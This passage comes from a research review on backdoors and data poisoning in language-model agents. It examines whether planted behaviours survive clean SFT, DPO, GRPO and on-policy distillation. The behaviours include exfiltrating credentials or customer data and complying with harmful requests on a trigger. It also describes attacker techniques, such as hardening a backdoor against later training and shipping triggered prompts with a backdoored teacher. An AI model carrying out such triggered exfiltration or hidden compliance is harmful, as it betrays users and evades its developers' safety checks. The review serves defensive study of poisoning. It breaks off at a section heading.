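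These results come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, also at 0.1%, the finished 4B agent produced the command on 3.2% of prompts for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one. Smaller amounts of poison also led to much lower rates. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare string, lowering the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the final rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%. Five models trained with only 250 poisoned documents each never produced the command after post-training.

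That last result seems to conflict with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But the behaviour was simpler, since the model only had to write gibberish after the trigger, and they measured it before any fine-tuning. Their documents were also longer, so the 250 contained about 420,000 tokens, close to the roughly 500,000 in the terminal-agent experiment's 2,500 documents. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore planted a gibberish backdoor reliably, but left only a trace of a specific command after a full training pipeline.

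Earlier work had already found that survival depends on the behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 0.6B to 7B on text with 0.1% poison, and then made them into chat assistants with SFT and DPO. They tried four behaviours:

- Writing gibberish after a trigger survived best. It appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was poison.
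- Repeating the contents of the prompt after a trigger, which could expose private instructions, also survived.
- So did a planted preference or false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas. This needed no trigger.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not survive. In an example from the 7B model, the trigger produced incoherent text instead of useful help.

The exception may occur because safety training works directly against that behaviour. The clean data contained many harmful requests with safe answers, and what the model learned from them could easily carry over to the same requests with a trigger attached. The data contained nothing comparable for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 finding that safety training on clean data may fail to overwrite a backdoor that researchers trained into a model after pretraining. Their own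 experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and they have no success rate from before SFT for most of the behaviours.

### Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model

Many developers start from a finished model that someone else released. Any backdoor in that model already works in the chat or agent format, so researchers can measure how much of it later training removes.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tests this in coding agents of 3B, 7B and 30B parameters. The backdoor makes the agent upload a file of passwords and keys when it sees a particular comment in the code. The attack success rate was initially 100%. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recordings of agents successfully fixing software. On 100 test prompts, the success rate fell to 8% for the 3B model, 20% for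 the 7B model and 7% for the 30B model. None of the models uploaded the file on matching prompts without the trigger.

More training on the original recordings helped only slightly. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7B model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. But when the researchers instead trained the 17% model on 4,871 new recordings, the rate dropped to 2% after 3,100 updates.

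The comparison does not establish that fresh data removes backdoors, because the runs also differed in other ways. The fresh recordings showed failed attempts at fixing software, while the original ones showed successes, and the run on fresh data was almost four times as long as the run it was compared with. The study also does not establish that the model was still good at its job afterwards, and any training that damages a model badly enough will damage its backdoor too.

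In an earlier version of the same experiment, the backdoor survived clean SFT more often. It still worked on 40% of prompts in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, instead of 20% and 8%. In that version, the data for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing could share some tasks, which might explain the better survival because the tests would be more familiar. However, only two complete recordings appeared in both the planting data and the clean training data, and only one in both the planting data and the test. Sharing tasks may be enough to matter, or survival may vary this much between runs. Either way, the 20% figure comes from one experiment and doesn't show what clean SFT does in general.

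Other agents kept their backdoors almost entirely. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied customer-service agents, which call software tools to look up and change orders, and agents that browse websites. The backdoor made them send the user's private information to an outside server. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for the customer-service agents and 100% for the web agents. The web result is more surprising because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed, and good examples of the same situations might have been expected to replace the malicious behavior.

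The backdoors may have survived partly because the later training was light. The customer-service agents saw at most 5,000 clean examples, twice each, for about 310 updates. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was one fiftieth of the coding agents' rate. But the web agents' learning rate was only 2.5 to 5 times lower than the coding agents', and their backdoor did not fade either. The backdoors may also have lasted because poisoned examples were common in the earlier training data, making up half of it for the customer-service agents and a quarter for the web agents.

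In smaller models, clean training has sometimes removed a backdoor completely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes some simple backdoors as a baseline. The backdoored models label sentences as positive or negative, but refuse to answer when a few rare tokens appear at the end. Fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70% in a 0.5B model, from 87% to 4% in a 1B model and from 46% to 0% in a 1.5B model. After further training on code and mathematics, the rate was 2% in the 1B model and still 0% in the 1.5B model.

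Another baseline in the same study planted the backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, without poisoned examples. This backdoor was less reliable at first but lasted longer. It initially worked on 49% to 69% of triggered prompts, and after both rounds of clean training it still worked on 51% to 55%. A backdoor can also partly recover during later training. For one variant of the rare-token backdoor, the success rate in the 1.5B model fell from 100% to 4% after the first round and rose to 17% after the second, so a low rate at one point in training may not last.

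A supplier can also prepare a backdoored model so that the backdoor better survives later training. In the 7B coding agent, this preparation raised the backdoor's success rate after clean SFT and GRPO from 20% to 76%.

### Reinforcement learning on clean tasks

Three of these studies continue training with GRPO, and a fourth, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), uses it on models straight after planting a backdoor. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues take the attacker's side. Planting the backdoor had made their coding agents worse at ordinary work, so they used GRPO to repair the damage. The table shows the attack success rate before and after GRPO in all four studies.

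| Agent | Point at which GRPO begins | Amount of GRPO | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, 4B, ordinary string, single try | After clean SFT and DPO | 10 passes over 200 tasks | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Coding, 3B | After clean SFT | 150 steps | 8% | 7% |
| Coding, 7B | After clean SFT | 150 steps | 20% | 20% |
| Coding, 30B | After clean SFT | 150 steps | 7% | 8% |
| Customer service | Straight after planting | 3 passes over 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
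| Coding, 4B | Straight after planting | 12 steps | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Coding, 9B | Straight after planting | 22 steps | 84.1% | 83.8% |

The changes in either direction are tiny, even though the reported KL coefficients range from zero to 0.02, and they are too small for the tests to detect reliably. The 3B, 7B and 30B coding agents each answered 100 triggered prompts once. With a true rate of 20%, a model could succeed on anywhere from about 12 to 28 of them, so GRPO could have removed a quarter of the 7B model's remaining backdoor undetected.

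In several of these runs, GRPO changed the models considerably in other ways. The customer-service agent went from completing 35.4% of its tasks to 45.3%. The 4B coding agent's average score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 24.1% to 35.6%, higher than the original model's 31.0% before the backdoor was planted. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the reward, which depends only on whether the agent completes the task. An agent that leaks a customer's address and then processes the refund correctly would receive full reward. This situation never arose in their run because the training tasks did not contain the trigger.

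Two of the other runs are weaker evidence, because it's not surprising that a backdoor survives when reinforcement learning teaches the model almost nothing. GRPO raised the 9B coding agent's score on the same terminal tasks only from 35.8% to 36.5%. For the 30B agent, planting the backdoor had already cut the share of software problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and during GRPO the share slipped from 5.3% to 4.7%.

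In a few tests, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than a point or two. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the conversation, the 30B agent's rate rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, a difference of six prompts that could be chance. On the same kind of test in the earlier version of the experiment, which had overlapping data, the 7B agent's rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. A model that becomes better at issuing commands may also become better at issuing the malicious one, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

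All of these runs are short. The longest in the table has 150 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Updates were often small as well. In the 3B, 7B and 30B coding agents, the highest learning rate during GRPO was a hundredth of the rate during SFT. The DPO stage in the terminal-agent experiment had about 220 updates, with a peak learning rate one fortieth of that in SFT. The amount of training may therefore be the main reason that backdoors seem to erode under SFT and survive reinforcement learning. The method may matter too, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to train copies of the same backdoored model with each method until both had changed by the same amount.

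These runs also don't test the case where reinforcement learning should work best, which is when the trigger appears in training and the bad response earns clearly less reward.

### Why some backdoors fade and others last

Clean training affects a backdoor because the two share weights. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* gives an approximate formula for the effect. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to give the bad response to a triggered prompt. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data and η the learning rate. One clean update then changes the backdoor loss by about

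ΔL_b ≈ −η · (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point the same way, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, training has no effect on it to a first approximation. The researchers measured a negative product in all three coding agents, which fits the steep decline during SFT. But the approximation holds only for a single small step, and the gradients change during training.

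The backdoor's starting strength also matters, and the attack success rate is a poor measure of it. A model that gives the bad response with probability 0.99 and one that gives it with probability 0.999999 both score about 100 out of 100. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 13.8 nats, so later training has to lower the second much more to remove the backdoor. The same study compared versions of the 7B agent that differed mainly in starting strength. After clean SFT, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of prompts and the strongest on up to 95%. Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they continued to pretrain a 6.9B model on clean text. They had used three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text to plant a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. All three versions began with success rates close to 100%, but the backdoor faded at different speeds. One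 version's rate dropped faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

**Trigger type.** In the terminal-agent experiment, the ordinary string triggered the backdoor far more often than the rare one in otherwise similar models. Most of that gap was already there after SFT. During DPO and GRPO, the rare string lost between a fifth and two fifths of its 32-try success rate, depending on model size, while the ordinary string lost less than a tenth. Given the variation between runs, this difference is only suggestive. The two tests also differ in more than the trigger. The requests with the ordinary string are about setting up computers, and one of them explicitly asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program is sensible and the backdoor only has to supply the wrong address. The rare string has to produce the same command in the middle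 of an unrelated job.

Boisvert and colleagues found that natural-sounding triggers are easier to learn. With 5% poisoned data, a trigger that read like a normal passage about web accessibility reached 98.2%, while a random-looking string of the same length reached 8.4%. They measured this before any clean training, but a backdoor that starts stronger will probably last longer. The rapid fading of rare-token backdoors in the small models of Cui and colleagues fits this pattern, though it is a little surprising because a rare string almost never occurs in clean data, so clean training has few chances to correct it directly. The choice of tokens also mattered in those models. In the 1B model, two triggers of the same length started at 87% and 100% and fell to 4% and 77% after the first round of clean training.

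**Model size.** Bigger models kept more of the backdoor when it came from pretraining, at least from 0.6B to 4B. The result also depends on how much clean text the model is trained on. In single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens ended at 20.8%, and a 4B model trained on 100 billion tokens ended at 0.8%. Backdoors planted in finished models showed no trend with size. The rates after clean SFT were 8%, 20% and 7% for the 3B, 7B and 30B coding agents, and in the simplest rare-token baseline the smallest of the three models kept the most. All of these models are far smaller than the largest current ones, so it is unknown whether the pretraining trend continues.

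**Clean training data.** How closely clean data resembles the poisoned data does not predict whether the backdoor survives. Clean examples of the same task nearly removed the backdoor from two of the three small sentiment models, but clean examples from the same source had no effect on the backdoor in the web agents. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Clean examples teach a sentiment model to give one of two labels for every sentence, which conflicts with refusing. A web agent chooses among many actions at every step, and learning to click the right button doesn't conflict with also sending data elsewhere. The failure of the harmful-compliance backdoor in chat models fits this explanation, since safety training taught those models to refuse the requests that the backdoor was supposed to make them fulfill.

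## Is the KL penalty what keeps backdoors alive?

The KL penalty probably isn't what preserves backdoors, at least in the experiments published so far. Backdoors have survived without it, both in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which had no KL penalty in these studies, and in reinforcement learning with the KL coefficient set to zero. It is harder to say whether the penalty makes survival more likely, because none of the survival studies trained copies of one backdoored model with different KL coefficients. Their SFT and reinforcement learning stages also differ in learning rate, length and data, and any of these could explain why SFT weakened backdoors while reinforcement learning mostly didn't.

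### The training settings behind the survival results

The table below gives the settings for three kinds of agent. The coding agents come from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the terminal agents from Hu and colleagues, and the customer-service agents from Boisvert and colleagues. The last column is the peak learning rate times the number of updates. This is a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move during the run, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update.

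| Agent and stage | KL penalty | Peak learning rate | Updates | Rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, SFT | None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 | 0.15 |
| Coding, GRPO | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 0.000075 |
| Terminal, SFT | None | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | About 11,200 | 0.45 |
| Terminal, DPO | β = 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 220 | 0.00022 |
| Terminal, GRPO | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Up to 250 | 0.005 |
| Customer service, clean SFT | None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | About 310 | 0.00031 |

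Boisvert and colleagues also ran GRPO, and the backdoor survived almost intact. They report neither the learning rate nor the KL coefficient, and without the coefficient we can't tell whether the KL penalty helped preserve the backdoor.

Two results show backdoors surviving training without a KL penalty. The customer-service backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after clean SFT. Syros and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in their GRPO runs, and one of those runs considerably improved the 4B coding agent without weakening its backdoor. Only the starting weights can have carried the backdoors through these runs.

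Where there was a penalty, it was usually weak. If half of the responses in a GRPO group succeed, rescaling gives the successes a reward of +1 and the failures −1. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty's weight on a token reaches 0.001 only when the policy makes that token almost three times as likely as the reference does. The terminal agents' coefficient was 20 times larger, which is still small beside the reward. Small penalties can add up if the larger reward terms cancel out, so the penalty may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to be the main thing keeping these backdoors in place.

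The DPO stage is a better place to look for an effect. Its reference was the frozen SFT checkpoint, which contained the backdoor, and its β of 0.2 works differently from a GRPO coefficient. The DPO loss on a pair of responses fades as β times the shift in their log-odds from the reference grows. The implied probability that the preferred response beats the other reaches 90% when that product is ln 9, or about 2.2. This takes a shift of 11 nats at β = 0.2 and 22 at β = 0.1, so the loss pushes the policy less far from the reference when β is larger. The backdoor barely changed during DPO, but that might have happened at any β, since the stage made about 220 small updates on pairs without the trigger.

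### Learning rate, updates and data

In the coding agents, the backdoor faded during clean SFT and then held steady during GRPO. Reinforcement learning and its penalty may not be what protected the backdoor, because the ceiling on weight movement was 2,000 times as high in SFT as in GRPO. In the terminal agents, the SFT ceiling was about 90 times as high as the GRPO ceiling and about 2,000 times as high as the DPO ceiling.

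The customer-service agents' clean SFT was about as small as a typical reinforcement learning run. It imitated fixed examples and had no KL penalty, yet it also left the backdoor nearly intact. The comparison is loose because the models and backdoors were different, and half of the training examples used to plant this backdoor were poisoned. Still, the result fits the idea that the amount of training matters more than the method.

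The terminal agents' GRPO run fits less well. It was short, but its learning rate was half that of SFT and 40 times that of the coding agents' GRPO, so its updates were not tiny. The 4B model's backdoor with the ordinary string still didn't weaken.

A controlled study supports the importance of the learning rate, though it measured ordinary abilities instead of backdoors. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1B-parameter students to match 8B teachers for 150 updates per run. They varied the learning rate and, separately, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11 to 14 points. Scores depended much less on who wrote the text. If a fivefold change in learning rate matters this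 much, the hundredfold gap between SFT and GRPO in the coding agents could easily explain what happened to their backdoors.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give the training method more weight in *Retaining by Doing*. When they lowered the SFT learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but also learned the new task less well, even after ten passes over the data instead of two. Reinforcement learning avoided this trade-off. Piskorz and colleagues found that a low rate could give both good task performance and little forgetting, perhaps because their students saw the teacher's full probabilities instead of single example answers. In both studies, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting. By analogy, SFT at the learning rates used for reinforcement learning should damage a backdoor less than the published SFT runs did.

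The data differed as well. SFT teaches a model to copy the wording and layout of someone else's text. GRPO mainly rewards completing the task, although the coding agents also received partial credit when an unsuccessful patch resembled the correct one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a linear model with one-token outputs that can express the same correct answer in several styles. Training it to copy one style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks, even if every training example is correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids this in the idealised case. The result is only suggestive for large agents, but a backdoor might well weaken in the same way, as a side effect of learning new phrasing.

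### No corrective signal

When the trigger never appears in training, nothing rewards the model for dropping the behaviour. This is the simplest explanation for why the backdoors survive, and it applies to all of the GRPO runs above. It also fits the loss of the harmful-compliance backdoor, since safety training corrected that behaviour on very similar requests.

However, the lack of triggered examples can't be the whole explanation, because clean SFT had none either and still removed most of the coding agents' backdoor. It explains why training doesn't target the backdoor, but not why side effects of training remove it in some runs and leave it in others.

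### Why training on a model's own responses stays close to the start

Reinforcement learning may have milder side effects because the model trains on text it already tends to write. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO with no KL penalty to train a 3B model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. As the model improved on each new task, its scores on older benchmarks hardly fell. Models trained with SFT lost much more for the same improvement. The comparison covered dozens of models with different settings and used the best trade-offs each method achieved, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

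They also prove that, under idealised conditions, training on the model's own responses with no KL penalty converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point. The proof assumes a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

For example, a model might start by answering "Lima" 60% of the time, "Lima, the capital of Peru" 20% of the time and "Quito" 20% of the time. The closest policy that is always correct drops "Quito" and keeps the two correct answers in their old ratio, giving 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. A model that learned from examples that always use the longer answer would be just as correct, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats.

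The exact solution for KL-regularised training gives the same 75 to 25 split as β approaches zero. In the ideal case, then, the starting point alone has the same effect as a very weak penalty, so removing a small penalty changes almost nothing. The proof assumes that the model can represent a mixture of any two policies it can represent individually, which may not hold for real networks. Real training can also drift toward one of several equally good answers, and a penalty would counteract that drift.

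The argument has a further gap for backdoors, because the theorem concerns distance on the training prompts, and these don't include triggered prompts. To conclude that the backdoor survives, we have to assume that staying close to the reference model on ordinary prompts also preserves behaviour on triggered ones. The main support for this assumption is the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL divergence on a new task and forgetting of old ones. Divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models they tested. The 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a small image classifier.

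Chen and colleagues report that even that link does not always hold in their experiments. In a small comparison in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT and on-policy distillation moved a model's outputs almost exactly the same distance, by a different measure, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. Two runs with the same drift could therefore have quite different effects on a backdoor.

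If the source of the training text determines whether a backdoor survives, SFT on the model's own correct answers should preserve one too. The evidence on ordinary skills is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on text from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but that generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data largely prevented it.

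### Sparse updates

Another proposal is that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged, including those that store the backdoor. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. This held across ten models and seven training methods, including GRPO and DPO.

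Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates to rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00006 disappears. When they repeated their training in the more precise float32, the models performed just as well and the updates were no longer sparse. Piskorz and colleagues found that sparsity depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, 85% to 90% of parameters were effectively unchanged, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one.

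In the coding agents' GRPO run, one update could change a weight by roughly 0.0000005. If all 150 updates pushed a weight of 0.02 in the same direction, the total change would be 0.000075, barely enough to round to the next bfloat16 value. Training code can add up these small changes if it keeps a float32 copy of the weights. Without that copy, it would lose nearly all of them for a weight of that size.

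Sparsity therefore seems to be mostly a sign of small updates, not a separate reason backdoors survive. It is also little help in predicting which behaviours change. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed parameters spread through nearly every part of the network, and even 5% of a 7B model is 350 million parameters.

### A pull back toward pretraining

Some researchers argue that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that, under this theory, each dataset pulls on the model in proportion to its size, and the pretraining text is vastly larger than anything that comes later. If the theory is right, later training should meet resistance, and the further it moves a model, the faster the model should revert once something disturbs it.

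*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) tests resistance with successive checkpoints from the same training run. In every model and dataset tried, training a later checkpoint on the earlier stage's data gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later stage's data. Elasticity predicts this, but the later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier state, so it's not very surprising that going back was easier.

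Elasticity might help explain why the terminal agents kept a backdoor from their pretraining text. It doesn't explain the coding or customer-service agents, whose backdoors were added after pretraining. A pull toward the pretraining text should weaken those backdoors, and the deeply planted ones faster. In the 7B coding agent, the strongest backdoors instead survived clean SFT best, though this is an imperfect test because ordinary coding examples don't train directly against the backdoor. Elasticity also doesn't depend on a reference model, so if it does preserve backdoors, it should do so with or without a KL penalty.

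### The closest existing test of the penalty

Chen and colleagues varied the penalty, but their models had no planted backdoor. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B parameters with GRPO on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, once with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and once with zero. They then measured how much performance each model had lost on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety tests.

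The penalty made little difference. Models trained without it learned about as much and forgot similarly little, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Instruction following was also the task on which GRPO lowered the 8B Llama model's other scores the most, by 3.4 points on average. Perhaps a penalty protects old behaviour only if training would otherwise disturb it, and most of these runs would have disturbed little even without one.

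This is fairly good evidence against a large indirect effect. Their coefficient was 50 times the coding agents' and 2.5 times the terminal agents', but the penalty rarely made a difference to behaviour outside the training task. However, average benchmark scores can miss a change in one narrow behaviour, and a backdoor may be more fragile or much stronger than a general skill. The researchers also had no reason to test the case in which the trigger appears in training and the penalty can act on the behaviour directly.

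### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would begin with one model whose backdoor works on about half of triggered prompts, so that the rate could rise or fall and GRPO would often have both good and bad responses to compare. Researchers would train copies with KL coefficients of, say, 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, keeping the learning rate, the number of steps and the ordinary prompts the same. They would also vary whether the trigger appears in training and whether the reward is lower for the backdoored response, giving 16 combinations. If the trigger is absent from training and the behaviour never occurs without it, the choice of reward shouldn't matter, which provides a check on the experiment.

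Theory predicts the final backdoor rate when the trigger is present, the reward gap is 1 and the code does not rescale rewards. Under the reverse KL, the rate should be about 12% with a KL coefficient of 0.5 and close to zero with 0.1 or 0.02. If the code uses the K3 estimate, which acts like the forward KL, the rate should be about 19% at 0.5, 5% at 0.1 and 1% at 0.02.

The case where the trigger is absent is closest to the published survival studies. The explanations predict different results for this case, and each suggests a further test.

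| Explanation | Effect of a larger KL coefficient when the trigger is absent | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty protects the backdoor | Survival rises clearly | Limit drift on ordinary prompts by other means; the backdoor should survive just as well |
| Nothing corrects the backdoor | Little or none | Add the trigger and reward the good response; the backdoor should fade |
| Training on the model's own responses stays nearby | Little, since even zero keeps the policy close | Use SFT on another model's text with the same learning rate and steps; the backdoor should fade more |
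| The updates are too small | Little | Raise the learning rate; the backdoor should fade under every method |
| The model returns to its pretraining behaviour | Little | Compare equally strong backdoors from pretraining and from later training; the later one should fade faster |

Several of these could be true at once. A small coefficient might have no effect at the learning rates used so far but start to matter in longer runs, so it would be worth repeating the runs with at least the two extreme coefficients at a higher learning rate.

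The penalty could preserve a backdoor by limiting the side effects of training or by holding the model to the reference's response to the trigger. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the backdoored starting model but penalise its distance from a clean twin, trained in the same way without the poisoned data. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the twins answer them almost identically, so either reference should limit side effects equally well, and even the clean one could protect the backdoor. If the prompts contain the trigger and the backdoored and clean responses earn the same reward, the backdoored reference should hold the behaviour at its starting level, while the clean one should reduce it.

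The measurements would also need to be finer than in most existing studies. Researchers could record the probability of the backdoored response as well as count successes, and each combination would need several random seeds. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between survival rates of 20% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 900 triggered prompts per combination, whereas the coding agents' tests had 100.

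## Can matching a backdoored model give the backdoor to a clean one?

Yes, researchers have trained clean models to match a backdoored teacher, and the backdoor usually transferred when the trigger appeared often enough in the training prompts. Weaker transfer has also occurred in training that never included the trigger. In on-policy distillation, the KL divergence is the whole objective, with no reward term, and the student starts without the backdoor. If the student ends up with one, the natural explanation is that it learned the backdoor by matching the teacher.

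### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, describes a simple loop:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The frozen teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same preceding text.
3. For each token, the code subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is positive if the teacher considers the token likelier than the student does.
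4. A reinforcement learning update uses these differences as scores, making tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The score at each position, averaged over the tokens the student samples, is the negative of the reverse KL between student and teacher. To train this way, code for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only one line changed, to replace the reference model with the teacher.

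The method is popular because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6%.

When the reward is zero, the exact solution for KL-regularised training is π* = π_ref for any β, so if the teacher answers "Quito" on 99% of triggered prompts, the ideal student does too. Thinking Machines calls the score "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher favours. With a backdoored teacher, that includes the backdoor. However, this solution applies only to prompts that occur in training, and a clean student may take a long time to reach it.

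### A backdoored safety teacher

Developers sometimes use on-policy distillation from a safe teacher to make a model refuse harmful requests. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that teacher has a backdoor. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The 3B teacher complied with 88% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 4% of those that didn't. The 7B teacher complied with 94% and 1%, respectively.

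The students started as the ordinary released models, which complied with 16% to 33% of harmful requests. The trigger made almost no difference to these rates. The researchers trained the students on 1,000 prompts without the trigger plus 10 to 100 with it, which they call 1% to 10% poisoning. The table shows how often each student complied with triggered harmful requests after eight passes over the data.

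| Teacher → student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 2% | 66% | 74% | 72% | 75% |
| 7B → 7B | 1% | 50% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 1% | 1% | 20% | 40% | 98% |
| 7B → 3B | 1% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 52% |
| 7B → 1.5B | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 84% |

Without the trigger, every student complied with less than 5% of harmful requests, so a developer who tested only requests without it would see a clear improvement. With 30 triggered prompts, for example, the 3B student's compliance rate on harmful requests without the trigger fell from 33% to 3.5%, but it complied with two thirds of the triggered ones.

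With only ten triggered prompts, eight passes of training lowered the 3B student's compliance to about 2%, with or without the trigger. The student learned the teacher's refusals first and learned to comply with triggered prompts later, so the backdoor was not left over from its earlier unsafe behaviour.

Transfer between models of different sizes needed more triggered prompts, at least in runs of this length. Some of the differences between neighbouring figures may be due to chance, such as the 7B student's drop from 83% to 67%. The success rate is weak evidence of how useful the harmful answers are. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful, but in both triggered responses printed in the paper, the student treats the trigger as an acronym and gives vague or absurd advice.

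*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this attack needs both a compromised teacher and prompts that contain the trigger. The experiment doesn't show that distillation alone creates backdoors. But an attacker who publishes a model with a recommended set of prompts could supply both.

### More training and more feedback

A backdoor that rarely works partway through training can still become effective later. When Luo and colleagues used ten triggered prompts, the 3B student's success rate rose from 2% after eight passes to 45% after 12 and 67% after 16. The 7B student reached 27%. In the two pairs they trained for 16 passes where the teacher and student differed in size, the rate stayed near zero with ten triggered prompts. When they used 30 to distil the 3B teacher into the 1.5B student, the rate rose from 1% after eight passes to 81% after 16.

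The number of times the student trains on a triggered prompt doesn't fully explain these results. Twelve passes over 10 triggered prompts and four passes over 30 both total 120 exposures, but the 3B student's success rate was 45% after twelve passes and 2% after four. The twelve-pass run also had three times as many exposures to ordinary prompts, which bring the student closer to the teacher in general and may make the backdoor easier to learn.

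Luo and colleagues attribute the slow start to how the student receives feedback. When the student refuses a triggered request, it is scored mainly on the words of its refusal. The teacher may assign a higher probability to a compliant opening, but this can directly make the student more likely to produce that opening only if the code scores it. The 3B student's most likely tokens began to match the teacher's more often before the success rate rose.

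This also explains why the choice of KL estimate matters. Sampled-token KL scores only the token the student wrote, while top-k KL scores the student's k most likely tokens at each position, so a compliant opening can get feedback before the student writes it. Transfer was faster with top-k KL in most settings tested.

The researchers also tried a defence called Lazy Defense, which uses sampled-token KL but clips each score to a fixed range so that no single token can cause a very large update. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The table shows the success rates when the 3B teacher trained the 1.5B student with 50 triggered prompts.

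| Training method | 8 passes | 12 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k KL, with k = 16 | 20% | 91% | 96% |
| Sampled-token KL | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Sampled-token KL with clipping | 1% | 1% | 20% |

Clipping delayed the backdoor in this student by roughly four passes. When teacher and student were both 3B models, the delay was much shorter. With the same 50 triggered prompts, the backdoor's success rate had reached about 70% under all three methods by the twelfth pass. Clipping makes large scores smaller but doesn't change their sign, so the student still moves toward the teacher, only more slowly. The scores all reach zero only when the student matches the teacher, including its backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure the success rate to decide when to stop.

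### Which part of the teacher's signal carries the backdoor

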